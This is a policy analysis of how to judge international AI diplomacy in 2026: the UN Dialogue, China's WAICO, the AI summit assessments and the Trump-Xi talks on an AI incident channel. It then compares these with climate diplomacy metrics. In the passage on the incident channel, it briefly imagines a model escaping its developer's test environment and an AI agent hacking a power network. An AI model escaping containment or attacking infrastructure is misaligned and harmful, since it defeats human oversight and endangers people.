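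The main proposal from Geneva was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing AI initiatives instead of creating a global regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes it as useful for making countries' rules work together, though it could not constrain the United States or China. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" as a first goal for 2027. In Chatham House's version, this would include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports.

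An observer could fairly easily check whether two countries with different AI laws had accepted the same incident report by the end of 2027. If they had, the Dialogue would have contributed to an outcome, but its contribution would be hard to isolate, because New York and California have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident without the UN's help.

The Dialogue is also harder to abolish than its short mandate suggests. The General Assembly created it, so the Secretary-General who takes office in January 2027 can't end it alone. Chatham House sees a greater risk that the UN will give it less priority.

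### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has 29 founding signatories. Xi Jinping told the July conference in Shanghai that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and promised to help align rules and technical standards through the new body. Chinese officials present WAICO as a partner that will help countries build their own AI, rather than as an exclusive club.

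China's case had become more persuasive since June, when an American order cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's strongest models. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) describes Chinese officials and executives in Geneva offering ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere free models that they could run and adapt themselves. This is a serious offer for a government that can't afford to build a model and doesn't want to depend on Washington.

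The organisation itself has achieved much less. Participants at the Brookings-CEPS forum said that it had few high-level signatories, no Western members and few African ones, and called it more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments. Kyle Chan, who writes about Chinese technology, argued more broadly that China's AI diplomacy does not have "much substance". A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that partnership with China leads to dependence on Chinese infrastructure, though the US government is not a neutral judge.

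China has not always promoted WAICO very hard. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that the head of the Chinese delegation in New Delhi spoke about global AI governance and the upcoming Shanghai conference without mentioning WAICO.

The 29 signatures are evidence of interest, and an organisation with a headquarters and a founding agreement could well last longer than a declaration. But this one has existed for less than six months, so it's too early to expect results. A published budget, a working secretariat or a first project with named recipients would each be a better sign than more signatures.

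WAICO also should not be credited with every country that adopts a Chinese model. Forum participants noted that China has built up other countries' AI capacity more through open models than through diplomatic commitments. Companies were releasing those models before WAICO existed.

Several people at the forum made a similar criticism of the American-led Pax Silica. They asked what it could offer members without a public framework or roadmap, and thought its funding was small for its goals. It does have a budget line and a pilot project at Panama's ports.

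### The Oxford Martin assessments

Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have assessed the AI summit series twice. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues gave three reasons for its early success. First, the summits filled a gap, since no other forum focused on the most capable systems. Second, they were held regularly but without any formal structure, which gave participants a deadline for turning discussion into commitments. Third, heads of government attended, which pushed companies to act and strengthened the position of their internal safety teams.

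The record of the Seoul promises only partly supports the second reason. Companies and governments both had the Paris summit as their target date, but only the companies produced much by then. Each company had promised a specific document, and outside groups were checking for it. A regular date probably helps only when someone is clearly responsible for delivering something by then.

Informality also has drawbacks. A new host has to organise a complicated event and secure commitments quickly, often knowing less about AI safety than the first hosts did. The summit's focus can shift with the host's interests, as it did in Paris weeks after the assessment appeared.

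In their July 2026 update, Velasco and colleagues found that the summit series had grown and was drawing wider participation, but its governance was still informal, its secretariat was ad hoc and the hosts still set its agendas. They concluded that these arrangements were limiting its long-term effect on policy. The table compares their 2025 advice with the situation in late 2026.

| Advice from January 2025 | Taken up? |
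| --- | --- |
| Keep advanced AI as the core focus | No; the Paris and New Delhi programmes were much broader |
| Meet every year, with technical meetings in between | Partly; New Delhi came a year after Paris, but Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi |
| Keep a small core secretariat from one summit to the next | No |
| Separate a small track on advanced AI from a broad public interest track | No |
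| Let leading AI countries choose hosts two years ahead from competing bids | Partly; the hosts are known up to 2028, but there is no open selection process |
| Have three successive hosts plan the agenda together | Partly; the next host sometimes co-chairs, but each host still sets its own agenda |
| Work regularly with the UN and the safety institutes | Little sign of it; the New Delhi text mentions neither the UN panel nor the Dialogue |

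Governments have mostly adopted the advice that requires them to give up the least money and authority. They can announce a future summit host without giving up either, but a lasting secretariat would need both.

Both assessments come from people with a stake in the subject. Bengio co-wrote them, and he also leads the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. The 2025 paper has two authors from Google DeepMind and draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. These connections gave the team unusual access to information about how the summits worked, but may also have made it more inclined to see the early summits as successful.

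The assessments only partly recognise the case for keeping the summits informal. Bengio's team published the first version of the safety report six months after Bletchley. The UN panel published its first report 21 months after the September 2024 agreement that called for the panel. Its members took only four of those months, and negotiating the panel's terms and choosing its members took most of the rest. A permanent secretariat for the summits would keep better records of past promises, but a very formal structure could slow the series to the UN's pace. The 2025 paper's proposal for a small core team, with hosts keeping control of their own events, is a sensible attempt to avoid that.

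### Which bodies would exist without a summit

The UN panel and Dialogue would almost certainly exist without the AI summit series. They come from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, and from an advisory body that the Secretary-General set up in October 2023, days before Bletchley. The Paris signatories' support for the panel and Dialogue may have helped in the negotiations, but the UN process was already well under way. WAICO also began outside the summit series, as a Chinese project from China's own conference.

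Britain, too, would probably have had some kind of AI institute without the summit. Sunak's government had announced the taskforce before it announced the summit, but the taskforce's original purpose was largely economic and emphasised Britain's own AI capabilities. The government turned it towards safety at around the time it announced the summit, in June 2023. The same worry about advanced AI seems to have led to both decisions, so the summit was not the only reason for the change, though it did give ministers a deadline for having something to announce.

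The summits' effect on the American institute is harder to judge. President Biden's executive order on AI was also timed to coincide with Bletchley, but officials had been preparing domestic policy for months. Without the summit, the United States might well have created a testing body a little later and with a different name. The summits had more influence on the network of institutes, because leaders agreed to it in Seoul, and national bodies on their own would have had less reason to organise so early.

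The International AI Safety Report is the result most clearly attributable to the summits, since governments commissioned it at Bletchley. Academics could have written something similar on their own, but probably without a panel of advisers from so many governments, including China's. Without the summit, governments would probably not have had a joint scientific assessment until the UN panel's preliminary report in July 2026, more than two years after Bengio's first version.

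## How to judge the US-China leaders' talks on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and AI came up each time. They have published no joint text on AI and signed nothing about it, so there are no signatures to count or agreed promises to score. Analysts have to judge the talks by what each government published, what officials told reporters, and whether anything follows.

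### Comparing two accounts of one meeting

The first step is to compare the two governments' readouts. A point that appears in only one may be something that government hopes for, or something the other would rather not publicize. A point that appears in both, in similar words, is much stronger evidence of agreement, because officials have probably negotiated the wording and neither government can easily disown it later.

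The grammar also matters, because "The two sides agreed" reports an agreement, while "Xi said that the two countries should" reports only Xi's position, however cooperative it sounds.

The second step is to separate what the leaders signed, what their governments wrote, and what somebody said afterwards. An official's remark in an interview is the weakest of these, because he may be paraphrasing and his government can drop the point by never repeating it.

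Neither step shows that anything happened as a result. To find out, an analyst can check whether a named official is responsible, whether there is a date, whether any promised channel works, and whether anyone later used it, though only the last of these is an outcome.

The Cold War hotline is an example of a clear pass. American and Soviet negotiators signed a memorandum in June 1963, with an annex specifying the cable and radio routes. The link was working ten weeks later, and the two governments used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967.

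### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024 provides a more recent benchmark. Both governments' readouts recorded that the leaders affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders signed nothing, but the statement passes the first test easily. It is also fairly precise, since it covers one decision and one class of weapon.

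The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so China's public agreement was the new part. Whether China changed anything in practice is unknown. Neither government named an official to follow up, set a date or offered a way to check, and outsiders can't inspect how either country would launch its missiles.

The Lima statement did not keep the two governments talking about AI either. Their officials had held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes what followed as a two-year halt in official engagement on AI safety. The Lima meeting therefore produced matching wording but no regular contact, while the 2026 meetings have mostly produced regular contact without matching wording.

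### Beijing, May 2026

The Beijing meeting does badly on the first test. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week, reports that China announced a bilateral AI dialogue as a result of the summit but gave no time frame, and that the United States had issued no similar statement. Trump's remarks to reporters on the flight home suggested that the leaders had discussed little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said they had not discussed export controls on chips.

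The two governments left Beijing without a chair, a task or a date on AI, but they were more specific on trade. They agreed to set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. According to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' assessments, the Board of Trade's reported task was to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods on each side, and the Board of Investment's American chair was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House said the Board of Trade was operating by late September, so Washington and Beijing can set up a body within four months when they want one.

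The dialogue announced in Beijing eventually led to further talks, so dismissing it in August would have been premature. On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two agreed to continue talks on AI safety, and that a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security was under discussion.

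It is less clear that the Beijing meeting deserves the credit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in the DigiChina collection, attributes part of the momentum to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, then began to worry that US companies could build such tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That gave the Chinese government its own reason to want rules on misuse and a way to communicate in a crisis, so it would probably have sought talks even without Trump's visit.

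### Washington, September 2026

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the last night, a Friday, and a Chinese text followed the next day. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, appeared a few hours before the fact sheet and said the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That is still true in that nobody signed one, but the US and Chinese texts contain the most solid result of the year, which someone judging the visit on Friday afternoon could not have seen.

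*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages together, which makes the comparison easy.

| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
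| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a communication channel for SI incidents | The same, for AI incidents |

The American and Chinese sentences are so alike that officials almost certainly drafted them together, which makes them close to a joint text. The American version has "by" November where the Chinese has "in" November. The difference is small, though a session in October would have fit only the American wording.

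The two sides' different names for the technology are more revealing. The White House stated that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a report of the outcome by China's state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. Either Xi did not agree, or he agreed to something narrower than the White House claimed. The mismatch is a good reason not to rely on one government's account of what the other agreed to, even though the label itself hardly matters.

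The texts give much less detail on how the channel would work. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. An incident might be a model escaping its developer's test environment, criminals using a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, or a fault in a military system. Each would involve different agencies and be embarrassing to a different degree, and a government could choose not to report any of them without violating the agreement.

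Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had earlier objected to global governance, and he wrote of these talks that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift" towards it.

The military result shows why the verb in an announcement matters. In Wu's (2026) paraphrase, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides had "agreed to sign" a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. An agreement to sign is a statement of intent, so an analyst should wait for the memorandum before recording it as a signed result.

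The channel had made no visible progress by mid-November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that the two countries had agreed to create it, and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By early December, ten weeks had passed since the agreement, the same time the Americans and Soviets took to get the hotline working after signing their memorandum. Neither government appears to have announced that the AI channel is open.

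### Shenzhen, November 2026

The leaders met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. The meeting produced two claims about AI, both hard to assess.

BigGo Finance, a news aggregator, reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase could mean rules that the two countries write together or rules that each keeps separately, and China's readout doesn't mention guardrails. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Either kind of agreement would therefore be a change for him.

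The second claim is potentially more important. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement from either government contained this. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
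- It should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched" without a human being involved.

These are three different commitments. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target. The second leaves out small actions but seems to cover a large one from start to finish, while the third covers only the launch. "Involved" is also vague, because it could describe an officer who approves each strike or one who watches a screen and could in theory intervene. The Lima wording required "control", which is stronger, but over a much narrower decision. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

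The Chinese readout, a Xinhua account carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on the right course* (Xiong, 2026), does not settle the matter. In it, Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The passage doesn't mention military decisions, and it gives Xi's view rather than an agreement. Xi had already said much the same in his opening remarks in Washington, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The readout does say that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship, but it doesn't use such wording in the passage on AI.

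The readout also leaves out the dialogue and the incident channel from eight weeks earlier. The omission is slightly worrying because the dialogue's next exchange was due that month. The leaders' conversation may have counted as that exchange, or officials may have met without publicity, but by early December neither government appears to have announced a separate session.

Without a Chinese text, Bessent's claim has less support than the Lima statement, which was only two matching sentences. He could still be reporting the conversation accurately. Xi may have agreed to a general principle, and his officials may have preferred not to publish it because it would invite questions about Chinese weapons.

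### The meetings side by side

| Check | Lima, 2024 | Beijing, May 2026 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same point in both governments' texts | Yes, on nuclear weapons | No; only China announced a dialogue | Yes, on the dialogue and the channel | No, on guardrails or military decisions |
| AI document signed | No | No | No | No |
| Official named for the AI work | No | No | Not in the AI passages; Bessent led for the US | No |
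| Date set | No | No | Yes, November 2026 | None announced |
| Working channel | None planned | None planned | Agreed; no public sign that it works | No news of it |
| Known later use | None | Further talks in September | No incident notice made public | Too early |

The Washington talks rank highest of the four. The Shenzhen talks would matter more if Bessent's broadest account of the outcome were accurate and both armed forces followed it, but Shenzhen and Beijing have the least substantial documented results.

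### Whether contact is itself progress

Some specialists think a table like this undervalues the meetings. Kelly and colleagues argue that the US and Chinese governments need to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network from American servers, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack, a crime or an accident. A call from someone they already knew could help, even if the two governments had never agreed on what counts as an incident.

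This view doesn't require much trust. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, says of the two economic boards that regular negotiation may not make either side reliable, but it can make surprise moves less likely. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, write that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but "still have plenty to talk about". In her September column, Thorbecke would count the talks as a success if each side learned enough about the other's fears and precautions that suspicion no longer justified reckless speed, and if both kept AI out of their economic bargaining.

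The sequence of events gives this view some support. Only China announced a dialogue in May, but in September the two countries issued matching texts. Reaching that point would have been much harder without the contact in between.

The opposing view is that talks commit nobody unless they produce a written agreement. A leader can say something agreeable in private and later deny it without consequences. Bessent gave three versions of the unwritten agreement in one day, and his successor or Xi's negotiators could choose whichever suits them. Talks can also make governments look responsible while they carry on as before. CSIS complains of leaders' meetings that favour "optics over substance", and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries' faith in AI as a way to compete makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

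Contact is also easy to cut off, and a working channel is of little use if one side won't answer. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had a line for such calls.

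Almost nothing from 2026 binds either government, as the sceptics say, but they tend to overrate written text. The Lima sentence appeared in both readouts and was followed by silence on AI. In Seoul, ministers wrote down a plan for risk thresholds and then let it lapse. Texts that nobody met to act on haven't achieved much more than meetings that produced no text. The September result is the most promising of the year because it includes a little written text and a little follow-up by meeting.

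### Evidence that would favour each view

The best evidence for the first view would be an incident notice that one government sent and the other answered, especially if the recipient then acted on it, such as by warning its companies or holding back from retaliation. That would be an outcome, while the impact would be a crisis that didn't happen, which outsiders could hardly ever confirm.

The number of notices wouldn't show whether the channel works, however. It could be high because of better reporting or more accidents, and it could be zero because there were no serious incidents, because governments hid them, or because they reported them in secret. A fairer test is to list the publicly known AI incidents that affected the other country and check how that country's government found out. If it usually learned from the press, the channel failed. One case to check is the use of "dangerous"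 Chinese models in cyberattacks, which Bessent mentioned in the CNBC interview. He didn't say whether anyone had raised those attacks through the new channel.

Some evidence would come sooner and be easier to see. A published list of contact points, a test message or a shared definition of an incident would support the first view, but only modestly, because each is still an output. The second view would gain support if 2027 began with no session of the dialogue announced, and more if China contradicted Bessent on military decisions.

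Another test is whether the talks can survive a dispute, and one has already begun. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The leaders still met and discussed AI. But Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the chip dispute as unresolved, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect it to strain relations. Thorbecke's condition that AI safety stay separate from the economic contest also looks hard to meet, because Bessent and He handle both. A trade dispute that ended their meetings would probably end the AI talks too.

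Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The simplest check will be whether both governments then publish a sentence on human involvement in military decisions. If they do, Bessent's claim will meet the standard of the Lima statement, and readers will be able to tell from the sentence's wording which of his three versions the leaders meant.

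## How progress in climate diplomacy is measured

Analysts often compare AI diplomacy with climate diplomacy, which has a much longer record. Governments adopted the first climate treaty in 1992, and since 1995 they have met every year except 2020 at a Conference of the Parties (COP). Nearly everyone accepts the tonnes of greenhouse gas that countries emit and the resulting warming as measures of the problem, and AI diplomacy has no equivalent. Even with these measures, it is hard to tell how much difference the COPs have made, and people looking at the same figures disagree about whether the meetings have worked.

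### From Rio to Antalya

The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change committed its members to preventing dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. At the first COP, in Berlin in 1995, governments decided that this was not enough and gave themselves two years to negotiate numerical targets for rich countries. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised that their emissions from 2008 to 2012 would average about 5% below 1990 levels. Developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against any treaty that exempted them, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

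The Kyoto Protocol is a good example of how much compliance with a treaty can differ from its impact. Every country that accepted a target and stayed in the protocol complied, nine of them partly by buying emission credits from abroad. But global emissions kept rising because the two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding target.

In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. A small group of leaders wrote a short accord instead, and the full conference only took note of it. Reporters mostly called the meeting a failure, but the Paris Agreement six years later included two ideas from the accord, a 2°C limit on warming and letting countries set their own targets.

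Under the 2015 Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review, each country sets its own target and all the countries review progress together at fixed intervals. The shared goal is to hold warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels while trying for 1.5°C. A country has a legal duty to submit a target and report on it, but not to meet it, which is largely why almost every government could join. Francesco Grillo of Bocconi University argues in Down To Earth's *Why climate summits fail* that diplomats achieved this near-unanimity with words that tend to be "empty".

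Governments completed the first joint review, the global stocktake, at COP28 in Dubai in 2023. In the closing decision, they agreed for the first time on "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems". They have made little progress on this since. At COP30 in Brazil in 2025, roughly 80 countries wanted a roadmap for the transition, and a similar number belonged to groups that rejected one, according to Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* (2025), a collection of short assessments from the University of Pennsylvania. The United States, which sent no delegation to Brazil, formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

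The most recent meeting, COP31 in Antalya, Türkiye, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Countries failed to adopt the main political text, the Antalya Pact, though the Turkish presidency counted agreement on 36 agenda items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The dispute was again about fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU for threatening to walk out unless the pact repeated the Dubai wording, in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write for the Third World Network, a campaign group that generally sides with developing countries. A European delegate would probably blame the governments that refused to repeat wording they had already agreed to.

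A count of 36 also gives every item equal weight. Chatterjee and Kung list decisions on finance, adaptation and technology among those adopted. The items that were not adopted included the work programme on cutting emissions faster and guidance on what national targets should contain, which are closer to the central purpose of the Paris Agreement. Both automatically go on next year's agenda.

### Inventories, targets and reviews

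Measurement starts with an inventory, a country's estimate of its own emissions. Officials calculate most emissions rather than measuring them directly, by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the amount of gas that each unit of the activity releases. If a country burns a million tonnes of a coal that gives off 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne, its inventory shows 2.4 million tonnes. Officials then convert methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a century, so they can add up all the gases as "CO2 equivalent".

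Emissions figures for fossil fuels are fairly reliable because companies sell fuel by quantity and governments tax it the same way. The figures for forests, farming and methane leaks are much rougher.

These uncertainties matter when the changes are small. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2025, give or take 5.5 billion, according to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty. UNEP therefore declined to say whether emissions had risen or fallen, and the figure alone can't establish that they have peaked.

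The Paris Agreement calls countries' targets nationally determined contributions (NDCs). Countries are supposed to submit a new one every five years, each more ambitious than the last. The current targets run to 2035, and many governments were late in submitting them. By the end of September 2025, only 60 parties, covering 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced one, according to UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025). By the following year's report, about two-thirds of countries had submitted one.

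Adding these targets together takes some judgement. China, for example, has promised to cut emissions 7–10% below their peak, so an analyst has to estimate how high the peak will be. Many poorer countries have one target they pledge to meet unaided and a stricter one that depends on foreign money. UNEP reports results for both.

Since 2024, countries have also had to report every two years in a common format. Each report contains the inventory, the country's progress towards its target and any support it gave or received. Outside experts check it for gaps and errors but can't penalise anyone. Before the Paris Agreement, rich countries reported regularly in detail, while developing countries had much looser rules. The poorest countries and small islands can still report less.

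The stocktake brings this information together every five years. Negotiators review only collective progress and don't grade individual countries, so a government that has done badly can endorse the conclusion that the world needs to do more. The stocktake is meant to guide the next round of targets. The second stocktake is due in 2028.

### The emissions gap

UNEP's yearly Emissions Gap Report, now in its seventeenth edition, measures progress more directly than the stocktake does. It estimates how much the world will emit in a future year if countries keep their promises, and compares that with how much the world could emit and still meet the Paris goal. The difference is called the emissions gap.

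In the 2026 report, the gap for 2035 is 16 billion tonnes for the 1.5°C goal and 6 billion for staying below 2°C, assuming countries meet all their targets, including those that depend on outside help. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), emissions need to fall 45% from 2025 levels by 2035, but full implementation of the current pledges would cut them by 11–15%.

The gap of 16 billion tonnes depends on a new benchmark. UNEP's older scenarios assumed that deep emissions cuts began in 2020 and that warming would exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, if at all. Since those cuts didn't happen, UNEP switched to a scenario in which deep cuts start in 2025 and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C, then returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The same pledges would have left a gap of 25 billion tonnes against the old benchmark.

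So the gap is 9 billion tonnes smaller, or 36%, without any country having promised or done anything more. UNEP published both figures and explained the change, but a reader who compared only the headline numbers in successive reports could easily mistake the change for progress. Although the gap is smaller, the new scenario requires faster cuts, averaging 5.7% a year compared with 5.0% under the older benchmark for 2030. It also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, and UNEP considers it uncertain whether anyone can remove that much.

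### Projected warming before Paris and now

UNEP also converts emissions into projected warming by 2100, which is the easiest way to compare 2015 with the present. IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large* gives the projections from the time of the Paris Agreement. RTL Today's AFP report *2.6°C guaranteed* (2026) and The Brussels Times' *‘Overshoot is not surrender’* (2026) give the newest. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, publishes its own estimates in *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026).

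| If countries | 2015 | UNEP, 2025 | UNEP, 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue current policies | Just below 4°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 3–3.5°C (first targets) | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Also meet all their net-zero pledges | No such pledges | 1.9°C | 2.1°C | 1.9°C |

The first row is the best guide to what governments are doing, and the other two show what they have promised. In 2015, meeting the pledges would have lowered the projected temperature substantially. Now, meeting every 2035 target would lower it by only 0.1 or 0.2°C, mainly because policies have caught up with weak targets.

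Small year-to-year changes in projected warming mean very little. Climate Action Tracker puts the range for warming under current policies at 2.2–3.4°C. It attributes the rise in its central estimate from 2.6°C to 2.7°C mostly to updated data and refined projections, not to major changes in policy. UNEP traced about a third of the 0.3°C improvement it reported in 2025 to changes in method. The pledge figure then got worse in 2026, partly because of the American withdrawal and partly because researchers revised their estimates of past emissions upwards.

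UNEP uses some of Climate Action Tracker's data, so the agreement between their projections is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. However, the fall in projected warming of more than 1°C since 2015 is much too large to be explained by changes in method alone. UNEP warns that these changes make direct comparison difficult, but still concludes that projected warming has dropped significantly.

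### Why one hot year does not break the limit

Scientists and UN bodies read the Paris limit as applying to an average over decades, because single years vary with natural cycles such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that raises the global temperature for a year or so. Some news outlets wrongly reported that the world had breached the limit in 2024, which the World Meteorological Organization estimated was about 1.55°C warmer than the pre-industrial average.

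If nineteen years average 1.3°C and the twentieth reaches 1.55°C, the twenty-year average is 1.31°C, so the hot year raises it by about a hundredth of a degree. Similarly, one cool year after the average has passed 1.5°C would not bring the world back within the limit.

A twenty-year average confirms a breach of the 1.5°C limit about ten years late, because an average centred on 2026 needs temperatures up to about 2036. Scientists therefore estimate the current level of warming by combining past measurements with the trend or with forecasts. Recent estimates are about 1.3–1.4°C, and Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to cross 1.5°C around 2030. UNEP calls this "imminent and unavoidable", a forecast based on the long-term average, not on one hot year.

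### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

None of these figures shows how much an agreement achieved. Around 2000, researchers at the University of Oslo and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, among them Arild Underdal, Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz, developed a formula for this that is now known as the Oslo-Potsdam measure:

**Effectiveness = (actual result − result without the agreement) ÷ (ideal result − result without the agreement)**

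The score is the difference the agreement made divided by the most it could have made. A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it solved the problem as well as possible.

Suppose countries would have emitted 100 units without an agreement, the ideal was 40, and they actually emitted 70. The agreement cut emissions by 30 units out of a possible 60, so it scores 0.5. Researchers can measure only the actual emissions. They have to estimate the other two numbers, and the score changes a good deal with those estimates.

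| Without the agreement | Ideal | Actual | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 40 | 70 | 0.5 |
| 120 | 40 | 70 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 40 | 70 | 0.25 |
| 70 | 40 | 70 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 70 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 70 | 0.38 |

In the fifth row, countries would have emitted less without the agreement, so the score is negative. That can happen if, for example, governments use a weak international target as an excuse to drop a stricter national one. The last row has the original baseline but a more demanding ideal.

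Helm and Sprinz tried the method on European agreements about air pollution and found a clear benefit that fell well short of the ideal. Air pollution was an easier case than climate change because fewer countries were involved and the chemistry and costs were well understood. For climate, an analyst would have to estimate what nearly two hundred governments would have done over three decades without an agreement. Oran Young, a specialist in environmental agreements, objected that such estimates are too uncertain to support a precise index. But anyone who says that an agreement worked or failed is assuming something about what would have happened without it, and analysts who use the formula at least have to state that assumption.

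Projected warming under current policies gives a rough illustration of how the measure applies to the Paris Agreement. If the 2015 projection, rounded to 4°C, represents a world without the agreement, 2.8°C is the actual result and 1.5°C is the ideal, the agreement achieved 1.2°C of a possible 2.5°C reduction, a score of 0.48.

That baseline is probably too high. The 2015 projection assumed governments would add no new climate policies, but without Paris they would very likely have added some, and solar panels would still have become cheaper. If those changes alone would have brought projected warming down to 3.3°C, the score falls to 0.5 ÷ 1.8, or 0.28. Someone who thinks cheaper technology explains the whole improvement would put the baseline at 2.8°C and the score at 0.

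The score also depends on the choice of ideal. With the 4°C baseline and an ideal of 2°C, the upper limit in the agreement, the score is 0.6. The "actual" figure in all these scores is a projection for 2100 rather than a result, and it will get worse if governments repeal their policies, as the United States has been doing.

### Whether the COPs failed or bent the curve

The case that the COPs failed rests mainly on the level of emissions. The world now emits well over a third more than it did in 1990, before the first COP. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes while 124 others added 7.2 billion, according to the UNEP summary reposted by Desdemona Despair. The chance of staying within 1.5°C is gone. Mohamed Adow, who directs the think tank Power Shift Africa, called this "a historic failure of political leadership", as quoted by RTL Today.

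Critics blame the failure on the COPs' consensus rule, which lets a few governments block a decision that most of the others want. Michael Mann, a climate scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perry World House that COP30 was "an abject failure" if judged by whether it kept warming below 1.5°C. He blames Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States for exploiting the rule, and suggests letting a three-quarters majority of countries decide. The collapse of the Antalya Pact a year later fits his account fairly well, though it isn't clear that a majority vote would make the outvoted countries burn less oil.

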